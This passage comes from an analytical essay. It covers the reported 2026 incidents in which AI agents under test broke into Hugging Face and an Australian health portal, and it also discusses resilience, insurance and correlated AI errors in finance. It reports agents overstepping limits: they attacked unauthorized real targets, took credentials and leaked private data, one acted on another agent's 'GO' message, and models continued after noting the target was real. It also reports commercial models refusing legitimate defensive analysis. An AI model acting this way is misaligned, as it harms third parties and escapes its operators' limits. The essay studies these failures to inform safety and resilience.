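OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most serious alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would have helped Knight and been quick enough at Hugging Face, but it would have been too slow for the Flash Crash.

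### How the victims found out and what they could repair

The victim of an intrusion usually has to correct it, by closing the security gap and replacing any stolen passwords. It can't do this until it knows about the intrusion. Hugging Face was in the best position because it had noticed the attack itself. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about credentials the agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

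Anthropic told the organizations it could reach three days after finding the incidents. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". The company then sent its notice to a public mailbox for reporting security weaknesses, and the message took another five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency.

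Some of the blame therefore belongs in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will examine why its own systems did not detect the access. Hawaii's emergency agency was also slow, but the public there knew that something had happened, whereas the owners of the Medicare portal had no reason to ask whether anything had.

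Hugging Face made ordinary repairs, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and closing the weaknesses that had let the agents in. A stolen password is worthless once its owner changes it, so this harm is largely reversible. The harm from copied data is harder to reverse. One agent put part of a private dataset into a public one, and deleting the public copy cannot guarantee that nobody saved it first. A developer can promise to erase whatever its models took, but the victims have to trust it to do so.

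The agents caused less damage than they could have. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was a simulation. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Some agents refused to take part because the attack was unauthorized, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

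It is hard to say how much of this restraint was luck. OpenAI trains its models to avoid harm, and any restraint that came from this training reflects a protection already in place. But roughly 700 agents joined in despite their training, and one agent that had paused over whether an attack was allowed went ahead when another sent it the message "GO". The agents were also seeking information, which they could get without destroying anything. A task that was easier to complete by deleting a company's files might have ended much worse.

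### Who would bear the loss

In principle, capital and insurance work as well for AI failures as for any others, and the losses in 2026 were small enough that this held in practice. Hugging Face paid for outside investigators and days of urgent work by its staff, and OpenAI delayed some of its research. Australia set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime.

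A mistake by a widely used AI model could cause losses at many organizations at once, as the CrowdStrike update did. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurance depends on most customers not making claims at the same time, and customers who rely on the same model may all make claims in the same week.

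### What the 2026 incidents add to the evidence

These incidents all had bounded outcomes, but counting them as recoveries would be misleading because the count would omit intrusions that nobody has found, which could include worse ones. Most of these incidents came to light because one large attack prompted two companies to search their records.

Anthropic's review is better evidence because it covered a defined set of runs, whatever their outcomes. The six runs with intrusions amount to about 1 in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several. In one of the six, the model stopped the attack on its own. In four others, the model continued after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. The model that stopped was the newest of the three involved, which Anthropic finds encouraging, though it cautions that three incidents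 are too few to establish a trend.

Both companies were running tests without the safeguards they apply to their public products. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in one of its tests when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. This is a good reason not to treat the July attack as typical of AI products. But it doesn't show how often those products will cause such failures, because people use them far more than companies run tests.

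The known recoveries contain some evidence of resilience. Hugging Face's monitoring and PyPI's automatic removal were already in place, and neither depended on the attacker being an AI or on its developer admitting anything. But there were long delays elsewhere, many runs ended on 12 July without explanation, and the agents did not pursue destruction. The same weaknesses made the earlier recoveries hard to interpret.

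OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that it "might be the last one we get". That could prove right if more capable agents become better at hiding what they do. But it is a personal forecast, and there is some reason to doubt it, since both companies found further incidents once they started looking.

### The case for relying on resilience

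The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This leaves time to build protections. Nobody can predict every failure, so they want governments to improve society's ability to limit the damage when failures occur. They also favor familiar controls on AI systems, such as monitoring, automatic shutdowns and giving a program access only to what it needs.

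Narayanan and Kapoor argue for building resilience, and their argument does not depend on society already having enough of it. The incidents of 2026 therefore weaken their argument less than they weaken the claim that past recoveries prove society is already resilient enough. The controls they recommend would have prevented or shortened several of these failures, but OpenAI, one of the organizations best able to apply such controls, had not applied all of them to its own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more optimistic about caution in high-risk work than the Hugging Face attack seems to justify, since testing a model's ability to hack is plainly high-risk.

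They also argue that AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more brittle. Hugging Face's experience supports both points. Its staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused much of the work because the models' safeguards could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. They switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own computers. Having this alternative was a form of slack, though an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

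### The danger of many systems making the same mistake

Financial regulators worry more about many AI systems reacting in the same way than about a single agent. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading and lending more alike. It also warned of dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, without anyone intending this.

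Suppose 20 trading firms each use a program that has a 5 percent chance of misreading a certain kind of news. On average, one firm gets it wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more firms are wrong at once is about 1 in 90 million. If all the firms use the same model and it always gives them the same answer, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are wrong. The average is still one firm, so a regulator who checked the firms separately would see no difference.

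Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Using models from different companies therefore adds less variety than it seems to.

Trading pauses like the one in the Flash Crash need traders who are ready to buy. If most traders relied on similar models that had misread the same news, the models could reach the same answer again during a five-second pause. A pause would still help people intervene if it lasted long enough for them to check.

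*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers a wider range of problems. They distinguish failures in which AI agents cannot coordinate from those in which they come into conflict or cooperate against people's interests. They also warn that a group of agents may develop abilities or aims that none of its members has alone. The concern was fairly speculative when they published the paper, but it describes the 1,200 agents at OpenAI quite well. Some of those agents put their own test results at risk to gather information for the group.

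Regulators' warnings about AI in markets are still mostly predictions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that only 2 percent of their uses of AI made decisions fully on their own. That share may have grown since, but AI models can be common in finance without controlling trades.

Experiments with AI traders give mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory study of herding, using language models instead of people. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, then decides whether to trade. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, and so copied others less. But they could still be led to follow the crowd when they were instructed to maximize profit and following it was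 the best way to do so.

This is mildly reassuring about one cause of crashes, but it doesn't test the regulators' main worry. The models in the experiment received different hints, whereas real trading systems may read the same news at the same moment and make the same mistake without copying each other.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, came closer to that situation by simulating a market in which language models' trades set the price. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, even when this lost them money, and some of the simulated markets produced bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that models with similar designs could respond to the same information in the same way and destabilize a market. His market was small and artificial, so the results show that such effects are possible but not how likely they are on a real exchange, where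 firms can limit their losses and people can switch the programs off.
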